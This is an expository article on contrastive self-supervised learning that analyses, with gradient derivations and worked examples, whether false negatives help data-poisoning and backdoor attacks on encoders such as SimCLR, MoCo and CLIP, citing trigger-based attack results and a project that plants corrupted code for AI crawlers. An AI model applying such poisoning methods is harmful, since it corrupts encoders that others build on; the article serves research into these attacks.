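# False negatives and data poisoning in contrastive self-supervised learning

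## InfoNCE, negative pairs and poisoned unlabelled data

Contrastive self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image (or sentence, or sound clip) and dissimilar outputs for copies of different images. It became a leading method in computer vision around 2020, and related methods match images with captions, queries with documents and shoppers with products. Without labels, training pushes apart many pairs of samples that show the same kind of thing. The training data often come from the open web, where outsiders can plant samples. Any claim that the wrongly separated pairs cause poisoning to succeed needs its own evidence.

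### Encoders, views and the linear probe

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called a representation or embedding. A good embedding keeps what later tasks need and drops the rest. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) describes self-supervised training of an encoder as inventing a target for each unlabelled image, then using ordinary supervised learning to predict that target. In contrastive learning, the target is another view of the same image, where a view is a randomly transformed version of the image.

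*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which transforms each image by cropping it at random, resizing the crop, distorting its colours and blurring it. Cropping alone works poorly, probably because most crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, so the network can match them by colour without learning what the photograph shows. SimCLR also places a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the loss. After training, the user discards the head and keeps the encoder.

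Researchers usually test whether the encoder has learned anything useful with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its vectors with labelled data, and report the accuracy on test images. SimCLR reached 76.5% by this measure on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, matching a common network (ResNet-50) trained directly on the labels. However, the probe measures only information that a linear classifier can extract. In an early experiment on speech, a linear probe recognised 64.6% of phones (the basic sounds of speech), while a classifier with one hidden layer recognised 72.5% from the same vectors. A fall in probe accuracy after poisoning may therefore mean that information has become harder to extract rather than being lost.

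### The loss

That speech experiment comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), whose *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* gave the InfoNCE loss its name. The loss is a multiple-choice test. The encoder receives one sample, the anchor, and a line-up that contains one true partner (the positive) and many other samples (the negatives). Training adjusts the encoder so that the positive scores highest. In the version that He, Fan and colleagues (2019) use in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, the loss for one anchor comes to

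$$\ell(q) = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad s_+ = q^{\top}k_+, \quad s_j = q^{\top}k_j$$

Here $q$ is the anchor's vector, $k_+$ is the positive's, and $k_1, \dots, k_K$ are those of the $K$ negatives. The scores are the dot products $s_+ = q \cdot k_+$ and $s_j = q \cdot k_j$. All vectors have length 1, so each score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they are identical and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The fraction is a softmax with temperature $\tau$, which turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's probability.

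If an encoder gave every image the same vector, all $K+1$ candidates would tie and the loss would be $\log(K+1)$, or about 6.9 with 1,022 negatives. To get a lower loss, the encoder has to bring the positive closer than the negatives. The negatives therefore discourage this constant output, which researchers call collapse.

A lower temperature gives more weight to negatives that lie close to the anchor, which are called hard negatives. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and another has 0.2. At $\tau = 0.5$, the closer one contributes about 3.3 times as much to the sum in the denominator. At $\tau = 0.07$, the value that He and colleagues used, it contributes about 5,300 times as much. With a low temperature, the encoder in effect learns from the few hardest negatives.

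### Where the negatives come from

SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch, the random group of images that the network processes in one training step. From $N$ images it makes $2N$ views. For any anchor, one of the other views is the positive and the remaining $2(N-1)$ are negatives, regardless of what the images show. Chen and colleagues varied $N$ from 256 to 8,192, which gives between 510 and 16,382 negatives per anchor.

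Large batches need a lot of memory, so He and colleagues designed MoCo (Momentum Contrast) to avoid them. MoCo keeps a queue of vectors from recent batches. At each step the newest batch enters the queue and the oldest leaves, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size. A second encoder computes the queued vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's weights, because vectors from a fast-changing encoder would not be comparable with each other. In the main ImageNet runs the queue held 65,536 vectors and the batch 256 images. An image therefore stays on as a negative for 256 steps after it enters, whereas in SimCLR it serves as a negative only for the other images in its own batch, a difference that could matter to an attacker who plants images in the training data.

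CLIP, a model from OpenAI, applies the same idea to images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned images they collected from the internet. Each image's own caption is its positive, and all other captions in the batch are its negatives. The loss also runs the other way, from each caption to the images. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N$ true pairings and $N^2 - N$ wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 negative captions, and each training step involved more than a billion wrong pairings.

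Other methods use no negatives. In BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), an "online" network sees one view of an image and learns to predict the vector that a "target" network computes from another view. The target's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's, and only the online network has an extra part, the predictor. A constant output would satisfy this objective perfectly, but BYOL did not collapse to one in their experiments. Grill and colleagues hypothesized, but did not prove, that the predictor and the slow target together make the constant solution unstable. SimSiam, introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), also removes the moving average. It avoids collapse through a stop-gradient, where training treats the output of one branch as fixed and adjusts only the other branch.

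BYOL and SimSiam are useful for studying how poisoning works because they train without negatives, so they cannot suffer from false ones. If a poison harms BYOL as much as SimCLR, its effect on BYOL must come from something other than false negatives.

### False negatives and how many to expect

A false negative is a sample treated as a negative even though it shares the anchor's class or meaning. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two photographs of dogs. One view of the first photograph shows the dog's head and another shows its fur. Training pulls the representation of the head towards that of the fur, but pushes it away from that of the second dog's similar fur. These goals conflict, and the easiest way to meet the second is to discard the features the dogs share. *Discovering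 Global False Negatives On the Fly for Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Balmaseda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still uses the term in essentially this sense, for both images and image-text pairs.

Whether a pair counts as a false negative depends on which classes the later task uses. Two dogs of different breeds are a false negative pair if the task is to tell dogs from ships, but a true negative pair if it is to tell breeds apart. The InfoNCE objective doesn't use classes. Its derivation by van den Oord and colleagues assumes that negatives are drawn from the whole data distribution, including samples of the anchor's class. Under that assumption, the optimal score for a sample is proportional to the ratio of its probability as the anchor's partner to its probability as a random draw. Same-class negatives are errors only if the goal is to group samples by class. *Debiased Contrastive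 Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) expresses that goal as an ideal loss in which every negative comes from a different class than the anchor, which can't be computed without labels.

If there are $C$ classes of equal size, a random sample shares the anchor's class with probability $1/C$, as in the model of Chuang and colleagues, so an anchor with $K$ negatives has $K/C$ false negatives on average. A SimCLR batch of 512 images gives each anchor $2 \times 511 = 1{,}022$ negatives. On average, about 102 of these are false if there are 10 classes, and about one is false if there are 1,000.

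| Source of negatives | Negatives per anchor | False, 10 classes | False, 100 classes | False, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, batch of 512 | 1,022 | 102 | 10 | 1 |
| SimCLR, batch of 4,096 | 8,190 | 819 | 82 | 8 |
| MoCo, queue of 65,536 | 65,536 | 6,554 | 655 | 66 |

A larger batch raises the number of false negatives per anchor but leaves their share of all negatives at $1/C$. In SimCLR, false negatives come in twos because every other image in the batch supplies two views. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 512, the average is about one false negative per anchor, but roughly 60% of anchors have none and most of the others have two.

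Real datasets are seldom balanced, and imbalance increases the expected number of false negatives. If class $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the data, two random samples belong to the same class with probability $\sum_c p_c^2$, which is smallest when all classes are equal in size. *Improving Contrastive Learning on Visually Homogeneous Mars Rover Images* (Ward, Moore and colleagues, 2022) uses a labelled set of Curiosity rover images in which one of 19 classes, "nearby surface", makes up 34.76% of the set. In a batch of 512 with that composition, this class alone would bring the average above 120 false negatives per anchor, compared with 54 if the 19 classes were equal in size. Rovers also take many pictures in quick succession, and two such pictures may share up to 90% of their content, so treating them as a negative pair is close to treating an image as its own negative.

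The count doesn't measure how close the false negatives lie to the anchor, which matters more than their number at a low temperature. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* (2020) used ImageNet's labels to track the 1,024 negatives that an improved version of MoCo scored highest for each anchor. As training went on, more of these were false negatives from the anchor's own class, because a better encoder places images of the same class closer together.

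### Alignment and uniformity

Van den Oord and colleagues explained InfoNCE through mutual information, the amount that one view reveals about the other: a lower loss guarantees more of it. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, noted that this account fits practice badly, since tighter guarantees of that kind often went with worse representations. They described the geometry instead. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, usually one with many dimensions, and two quantities describe how an encoder $f$ arranges the data on it:

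$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\left[\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{2}}\right]$$

In the alignment formula, $(x,y)$ is a positive pair, meaning two views of one sample, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs. Alignment is the distance between the two views' embeddings, raised to a power $\alpha > 0$ and averaged, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. In the uniformity formula, $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the data, and $t > 0$ sets how fast the penalty for closeness fades with distance. Lower is again better. A collapsed encoder scores 0, the worst value, while an encoder that spreads its outputs evenly scores close to −4 when $t = 2$ and there are many dimensions.

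Wang and Isola proved that InfoNCE pursues both aims when negatives are plentiful. As their number $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\left[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\right]\right]$$

and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. Only perfect alignment minimises the first term. A perfectly even spread, where one is possible, minimises the second. No encoder can reach both on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment puts all views of an image on a single point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

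The sample $x^-$ in the second term is drawn from all the data, including the anchor's own class, so spreading the points evenly pushes the anchor away from false negatives as well as true ones. This need not scatter a class, because each class can occupy its own patch of the sphere while the points as a whole cover it evenly. A linear classifier can then separate the patches. But the two measures alone do not favour this arrangement over one in which the classes are mixed together. Something else has to hold each class together, such as overlap between views of different images or the kind of function the network learns easily.

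### The attacker

Poisoning attacks a model through its training data. Nobody can inspect 400 million captioned pictures by hand, and some people have a motive to tamper with web data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a January 2026 project that gives website owners links to corrupted data to hide in their pages, so that AI companies' crawlers will collect the data. The data are code with planted errors, aimed at language models rather than contrastive encoders, but crawlers gather pictures from the same web.

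Work on contrastive learning usually assumes an attacker who can add samples to the unlabelled training set or alter existing ones. The share of such samples is the poisoning rate. The attacker cannot tamper with the training code, the random views, the encoder's weights or the labels later used to build a classifier. Studies differ in what else they assume, such as whether the attacker knows which training method the victim will use. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) also covers attackers who take part in federated learning, where many parties train a shared encoder and send in model updates. These attackers are stronger because they control part of the training itself.

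An availability attack, or indiscriminate poisoning, aims to make the encoder useless for everyone, and its success is measured by the drop in linear-probe accuracy. A targeted attack leaves the encoder sound in general but makes it place one particular input, such as a photograph of a certain person, among the vectors of a class the attacker has chosen. A backdoor does the same for any input that carries a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, while the encoder treats inputs without the trigger normally. For targeted attacks and backdoors, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs that end up in the chosen class, alongside the accuracy on clean inputs. Both measures are needed because a backdoor can succeed almost every time without changing the probe accuracy.

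An attacker with no access to labels can still cause a particular wrong label, because the victim supplies the labels when training a classifier on the encoder. If the encoder places triggered images close to, say, trucks, a classifier trained on clean, correctly labelled trucks will assign that whole region to trucks, including the triggered images. The same fault affects everyone who builds on that encoder.

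Researchers have successfully poisoned contrastive encoders, and a planted image can affect training in two ways. First, it supplies a positive pair. If a picture contains both a trigger and a truck, one random crop may catch the trigger and another the truck, and training then pulls their embeddings together. This is a false positive, a pair treated as two views of the same thing although the contents differ. With CLIP, the attacker does not depend on random crops, because whoever writes the caption chooses the positive. Second, the planted image serves as a negative for other anchors, and only this route relates to false negatives. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an anchor in a SimCLR batch of 512 has about one poisoned negative among 1,022, no more than the number of false negatives it would have anyway with 1,000 balanced classes. At such rates, this route matters only if a poisoned negative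 carries more weight than an ordinary one, which a suitably crafted image can do.

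## How a crafted negative changes the gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the encoder's weights a little the opposite way. The harm a planted negative can do is therefore limited by the size of its contribution to the gradient, which a short formula gives for InfoNCE.

### The gradient for one anchor

The loss for one anchor splits into two terms:

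$$\ell(q) = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log Z, \qquad Z = e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}$$

Let $p_j = e^{s_j/\tau}/Z$ be negative $j$'s share of the softmax and $p_+ = e^{s_+/\tau}/Z$ the positive's share, so that all the shares add up to 1. Differentiating the loss with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}$$

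Each score is a dot product with the anchor's vector $q$, so the derivative of $s_j$ with respect to $q$ is simply $k_j$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j k_j - (1-p_+)\,k_+\right]$$

which is the form that *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* uses. Training moves $q$ against this gradient, towards the positive with strength $(1-p_+)/\tau$ and away from each negative with strength $p_j/\tau$. A negative's push is thus proportional to its softmax share, and the loss pushes hardest on whatever looks most like the anchor.

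Because the shares add up to 1, the pull on the positive score equals the pushes on all the negative scores combined. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, used this fact to define the relative penalty on a negative, which is the fraction of the total push that falls on it:

$$r_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

They proved that these fractions become strictly more concentrated as the temperature falls, unless all negatives are equally similar to the anchor.

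In SimCLR, the negative's vector also moves, because it receives the gradient $p_j q/\tau$. The vectors in MoCo's queue receive no gradient, so a planted image in the queue pushes the anchor's vector while its own stays fixed.

Normalization weakens the push from a near-identical negative image. The network rescales its raw output $w$ to length 1 to obtain $q$, so only the part of the push that runs along the unit sphere affects $w$. A derivation in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) shows that a negative at similarity $s$ moves $w$ with strength $p_j\sqrt{1-s^2}/(\tau\lVert w\rVert)$. The square root falls from 0.44 at a similarity of 0.9 to 0.14 at 0.99, and is zero for identical vectors.

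### A worked example

The following is an illustrative calculation, not a measurement. A SimCLR batch of 512 images gives an anchor 1,022 negatives. Suppose that the positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, that one false negative also has 0.9, and that the other 1,021 negatives lie near 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the positive and the false negative each contribute $e^{9} \approx 8{,}103$ to $Z$, and the rest contribute 1 each. The false negative's share is

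$$\frac{8{,}103}{2 \times 8{,}103 + 1{,}021} \approx 47\%$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the two close samples contribute only $e^{1.8} \approx 6$ each, and the false negative's share falls to about 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.1, using ten near-copies instead of one gives them a combined share of about 90%.

| Temperature | Near-copies at 0.9 | Their share of the softmax | Their share of the total push |
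|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The last column leaves out the positive, as Wang and Liu's relative penalty does. A single near-copy with similarity $s$ outweighs all $K$ other negatives together when $e^{s/\tau} > K$, or equivalently when $\tau < s/\ln K$. For a similarity of 0.9, that threshold is about 0.13 with 1,022 negatives and about 0.08 with MoCo's 65,536.

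The effect on the anchor also depends on where the near-copy lies. If it sits exactly on top of the positive, its push partly cancels the positive's pull, so the anchor is pulled in the same direction but only about half as strongly as it would be without the near-copy. If the near-copy lies at the same distance on another side of the anchor, the anchor moves sideways, towards whatever distinguishes the positive from the near-copy. When both show the same kind of object, those differences are incidental, such as background or lighting. *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (Cai, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) suggests this is why very similar negatives might harm an encoder.

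In the example, the push that reaches the raw output peaks at a similarity of roughly 0.9, so a near-copy of the anchor serves an attacker better than a perfect copy. Raising the similarity from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the near-copy's share from 47% to 69%, but the square-root factor shrinks faster, and the push falls by about half.

The push also weakens as the two samples move apart. If training lowers the near-copy's similarity from 0.9 to 0.7, its share drops from 47% to 11%, and at 0.5 it is under 2%. The push stays large only if the network keeps placing the two samples close together, as it will when their pixels differ very little. Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave the extreme case of one image that appears twice in a dataset. They argued for hard negatives in general but left out the very closest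 ones, partly for this reason.

### Temperature and hardness in real training

Wang and Liu worked out what happens at both ends of the temperature scale. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the loss approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max\left[s_{\max} - s_+,\ 0\right]$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the score of the closest negative. All other negatives drop out. As $\tau$ grows without limit, every negative gets the same push however similar it is. Neither extreme trains a good encoder. In their experiments the first taught the network nothing useful, and the second reached 74.8% linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), against 83.3% for ordinary InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.3. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) derives the low-temperature behaviour from statistical physics: the softmax is a Gibbs distribution, which settles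 on the lowest-energy state as a system cools, and here the lowest-energy state is the most similar candidate.

They trained encoders at several temperatures between the extremes and measured the resulting similarity between images of the same class, which they called tolerance.

| Temperature | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Same-class similarity, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 79.8% | 0.04 | 71.5% |
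| 0.3 | 83.3% | 0.18 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 82.7% | 0.33 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | 82.2% | 0.37 | 63.6% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, low temperatures drove images of the same class apart, as the gradient predicts. But similarity within a class is a poor measure of quality by itself, since a collapsed encoder would score a perfect 1. Accuracy rose with temperature at first, was highest at 0.2 or 0.3, and then fell. In the worked example, a single near-copy at 0.2 takes only 7.5% of the softmax, so a victim who tunes the temperature for accuracy may already have weakened attacks that use false negatives.

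Cai and colleagues tested this more directly by using ImageNet's labels to delete every same-class negative during MoCo training. This raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.6% at a temperature of 0.07, and from 67.5% to 68.1% at 0.2, the default in their version of MoCo. False negatives therefore reduced accuracy about three times as much at the lower temperature. Even there, removing all of them gained less than two percentage points, a modest effect for an attacker to exploit. However, these were natural false negatives, and crafted ones could lie closer to the anchor.

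What counts as a low temperature depends on the number of negatives, because each negative's share shrinks as more are added. In the worked example, at a temperature of 0.1, the near-copy's share falls from 47% with 1,022 negatives to 33% with 8,190 and 10% with 65,536. *Concrete Jungle* (2026) reports a similar drop in actual training runs, where the gradient on the hard negative was more than 0.32 times the positive's at a batch size of 256 and less than 0.2 times at 1,024. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows, for a simplified set of similarities, that a temperature can give well-behaved gradients with one negative but not with fifteen.

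A larger batch gives no such protection against a fixed poisoning rate, because the number of poisoned negatives grows in proportion to the batch. At a rate of 0.1%, MoCo's queue holds about 66 poisoned vectors. If all of them had a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and the rest were near 0, they would supply 89% of the total push at a temperature of 0.1, the same share as one near-copy among 1,022 negatives.

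A negative can push strongly on the encoder without harming it. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) describes AdCo, which replaces the stored negatives with adjustable vectors and moves them to increase the loss. Each vector moves towards the anchors in proportion to its softmax share, which is what an attacker who could edit the negatives directly would do. AdCo does this to improve the encoder, since harder negatives force it to learn finer distinctions. A crafted negative harms the encoder only if it forces a distinction that later tasks need the encoder to ignore, as a false negative does. An attacker also has less control than AdCo, because they can change the negatives only by editing pixels, which pass through an encoder that changes throughout training.

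### The attacker's budget against the natural rate

Suppose an attacker poisons 0.5% of the training set with images that all resemble one class. About five of an anchor's 1,022 negatives are then poisoned. If the anchor belongs to that class, all five are false negatives, added to those that occur anyway. The total rises from 102 to 107 with ten balanced classes, which is hardly noticeable, but from one to six with 1,000 classes.

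The count increases only if the attacker adds new images or alters images from other classes. Altering images already in the class can change only how close they are to the anchor, not the count.

A second illustrative calculation adds closeness to the comparison. The five poisoned negatives have a similarity of 0.9, the natural false negatives 0.7, and the other negatives near 0. The positive is again at 0.9.

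| Balanced classes | Natural false negatives | With poison | Poison's share at $\tau = 0.1$ | Poison's share at $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 107 | 25% | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 67% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 80% | 3% |

At the low temperature, five close negatives receive a quarter of the softmax weight even among 102 natural ones. This may understate their share, because the similarity between two images of the same class is typically well below 0.7. Wang and Liu's averages for CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. But averages don't show the few natural false negatives that lie very close, which are the ones that compete with the poison. At the higher temperature, the poison's share stays at 2% to 3% regardless of the number of classes.

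The false-negative route could therefore matter for a rare class, at a low temperature, if the planted samples lie very close to real ones. It should matter little if classes are few and large, if the temperature is around 0.5, or if the planted samples are no closer to the anchor than ordinary members of its class. *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning* found that the softmax shares were fairly flat at the start of training and became concentrated on fewer and fewer negatives later, so a planted negative also has little effect until the encoder has learned to place it near its targets.

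Even in the favourable case, the attack needs many planted images and mainly affects one class. In a dataset the size of ImageNet, 0.5% is about 6,400 images, five times as many as the attacked class contains. For anchors from the other 999 classes, the planted images are ordinary true negatives. The attack is therefore better suited to damaging one rare class than to ruining a whole encoder, unless the attacker plants many more images across many classes.

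Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* that false negatives, by pushing members of a class apart, leave many of them near the boundaries with other classes, where a small change to a test image can flip its label. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.19 times the distance within them for a self-supervised encoder, and 1.98 times for one trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The supervised loss pulls same-class images together as well as no longer pushing them apart, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives. The paper also concerns tampering with inputs after training, which is not poisoning.

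### The route through positive pairs

A poisoned image can also act through the positive term of the gradient, as a false positive pair in which one crop shows a trigger and the other a truck. The pull between the two crops has strength $(1-p_+)/\tau$, whereas the push from a negative has strength $p_j/\tau$. If the crops start out unrelated, with a similarity near 0 like everything else in the batch, then $p_+$ is about 1 in 1,023 and the pull is at 99.9% of its maximum at any temperature. A poisoned negative needs a low temperature and a close resemblance to the anchor to get comparable weight. The poisoned image also supplies its own positive pair every time it enters a batch, regardless of the other images there.

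The crops need not separate the trigger from the object. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, added a faint periodic pattern across the whole of each poisoned image, so that every crop contains both the pattern and the object. To explain why this works, they assumed that the encoder represents a poisoned image $x_*$ as a mixture of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$, so that $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$ for some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Let $S_{xx}$ be the similarity between two views of the clean image, $S_{rr}$ the similarity between two views of the trigger, and $S_{xr}$ the average similarity between a view of one and a view of the other. The similarity of two views of the poisoned image is then

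$$(1-\alpha)^2\,S_{xx} + \alpha^2\,S_{rr} + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,S_{xr}$$

Training raises this sum. The first two terms compare the clean image with itself and the trigger with itself. The last term compares the trigger with the clean image, and raising it brings the trigger closer to the target class. Its coefficient $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is largest when trigger and image contribute equally, and shrinks to zero as either dominates. Real encoders satisfy the mixture assumption only approximately, but a measurement fits the prediction. As the trigger grew stronger, the share of target-class images among a triggered image's nearest neighbours rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0.

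This argument doesn't involve negatives, so the attack should also work on methods that don't use them, and it does. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Li and colleagues' trigger sent 61.9% of triggered images to the chosen class under BYOL, 74.9% under SimSiam and 85.3% under SimCLR. On ImageNet-100, the attack succeeded less often against SimCLR (20.4%) than against BYOL (37.9%) or SimSiam (39.2%), so SimCLR's higher figure on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that negatives help the attacker.

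### Why poisoned images push each other apart

A backdoor works only if the embeddings of its poisoned images cluster in one region of the sphere, close to the target class. But SimCLR and MoCo also use those images as negatives for one another. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a poisoned anchor in a SimCLR batch of 512 has about ten other poisoned views among its negatives. If the shared trigger gives them all a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the anchor, they take about 90% of the softmax at a temperature of 0.1, as in the ten-copy case from the worked example. The more similar the trigger makes the poisoned images, the more strongly the loss pushes them apart. Clean images of the target class are also negatives for the poisoned ones, so the loss also pushes the poisoned images away from the class the attacker wants them near.

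The negative term is therefore an obstacle to a backdoor. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weak results of earlier attacks, which stamped the same trigger on every image, to this term and the random image transformations. Sun and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce a slightly different trigger for each image, testing it repeatedly against a simulated victim. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, their attack on SimCLR put 91.3% of triggered images in the target class, compared with 32.2% for Li and colleagues' fixed pattern.

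They also tracked alignment and uniformity on the poisoned images during SimCLR training. Their images had better-aligned views and stayed less evenly spread than those of the two earlier attacks, as the explanation predicts. But poisoned images that gather near a target class are less spread out by definition, so the measurement may reflect the attack's success rather than its cause. The result does fit an account in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), in which the trigger's features tie the poisoned images to one another and the depicted object's features tie them to the target class. Triggers that vary from image to image could preserve the tie to the target class while leaving less similarity among the poisoned images for the negative term to reduce.

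Backdoors did not consistently succeed more often against methods without negatives in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Their trigger did slightly better against BYOL, which has no negatives, than against SimCLR on all three datasets they tested, with 94.8% against 91.3% on CIFAR-10. But it reached only 84.6% on CIFAR-10 against SimSiam, which also has no negatives. They had optimised the trigger against a simulated SimSiam victim, which should have helped the attack on SimSiam if anything. The resistance from negatives follows from the gradient, but in these experiments other differences between the training methods affected the attack at least as much.

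## What the theorems say about false negatives and tampered samples

The gradient describes a single training step. A separate line of theory deals with how well the trained encoder will perform on a later classification task. The earliest work in this line quantified how much false negatives reduce that performance.

### Latent classes and the collision bound

*A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019; often cited under the name of a co-author, Saunshi) assumes that unlabelled data come from hidden categories called latent classes. Each class $c$ occurs with probability $\rho(c)$ and has its own distribution of samples. A positive pair is two independent draws from one class. A negative is a draw from all the data, so it may come from the anchor's class, an event the paper calls class collision. This happens with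 probability $\kappa = \sum_c \rho(c)^2$, which is $1/C$ for $C$ equally likely classes.

With one negative, the contrastive loss of an encoder $f$ is

$$L_{\text{con}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) - f(x)^{\top}f(x^-)\right)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is a convex function that falls as the positive's lead over the negative grows, scaled so that $\ell(0) = 1$. One choice of $\ell$ gives InfoNCE with a single negative and a temperature of 1, apart from the base of the logarithm. The loss splits into a part with collisions and a part without:

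$$L_{\text{con}}(f) = \kappa\, L_{=}(f) + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\neq}(f)$$

To connect this loss with classification, they used the mean classifier, which assigns a sample to the class whose average embedding has the largest dot product with it. Let $L_{\text{sup}}$ be its average loss when it has to tell two random classes apart. If we replace the positive and the negative by the averages of their classes, a convex loss can only fall (this is Jensen's inequality). When the two classes differ, the result is exactly the loss of the mean classifier. When they coincide, the two averages cancel and the loss is $\ell(0) = 1$. Therefore $L_{\text{con}} \geq (1-\kappa)L_{\text{sup}} + \kappa$, or

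$$L_{\text{sup}}(f) \leq \frac{L_{\text{con}}(f) - \kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

A low contrastive loss thus guarantees a low classification loss. But collisions may keep the contrastive loss high, and how high depends on how widely each class is spread. Arora and colleagues measured this spread by

$$s(f) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\sqrt{\lVert \Sigma_c \rVert}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim c}\lVert f(x)\rVert\right]$$

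where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings of class $c$. The square root is the standard deviation of the class along the direction in which it varies most. They proved that $L_{=}(f) - 1$ is at most a constant $b$ times $s(f)$, which leads to their main bound:

$$L_{\text{sup}}(\hat f) \leq L_{\neq}(f) + \frac{b\,\kappa}{1-\kappa}\, s(f) + \frac{G_M}{1-\kappa}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the encoder that minimises the loss on $M$ training examples, $f$ is any encoder the network could represent, and $G_M$ is a sampling error that shrinks as $M$ grows.

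The middle term is the penalty for false negatives. The factor $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ is 1/9 with ten equal classes and 1/999 with 1,000. With $K$ negatives instead of one, the coefficient grows to roughly $K/C$ as long as $K$ is much smaller than $C$. The penalty also depends on the spread, so it is zero for an encoder that maps each class to a single point, however many false negatives are sampled.

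A small example in the paper shows that false negatives can make training choose a useless encoder. It has two classes of two points each, and training can choose between two encoders. One separates the classes perfectly but places the two members of each class far apart. The other maps everything to zero. The first has the higher contrastive loss because false negatives penalise the spread within each class, so training chooses the second.

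### What the assumptions do

The assumption about positive pairs matters most. In this model, the positive is a fresh sample of the same class, so a photograph of one dog can be paired with a photograph of another. The positive term then pulls the whole class together, which directly opposes the push from false negatives. Real training makes both views from one image, so the positive term doesn't directly pull different images together.

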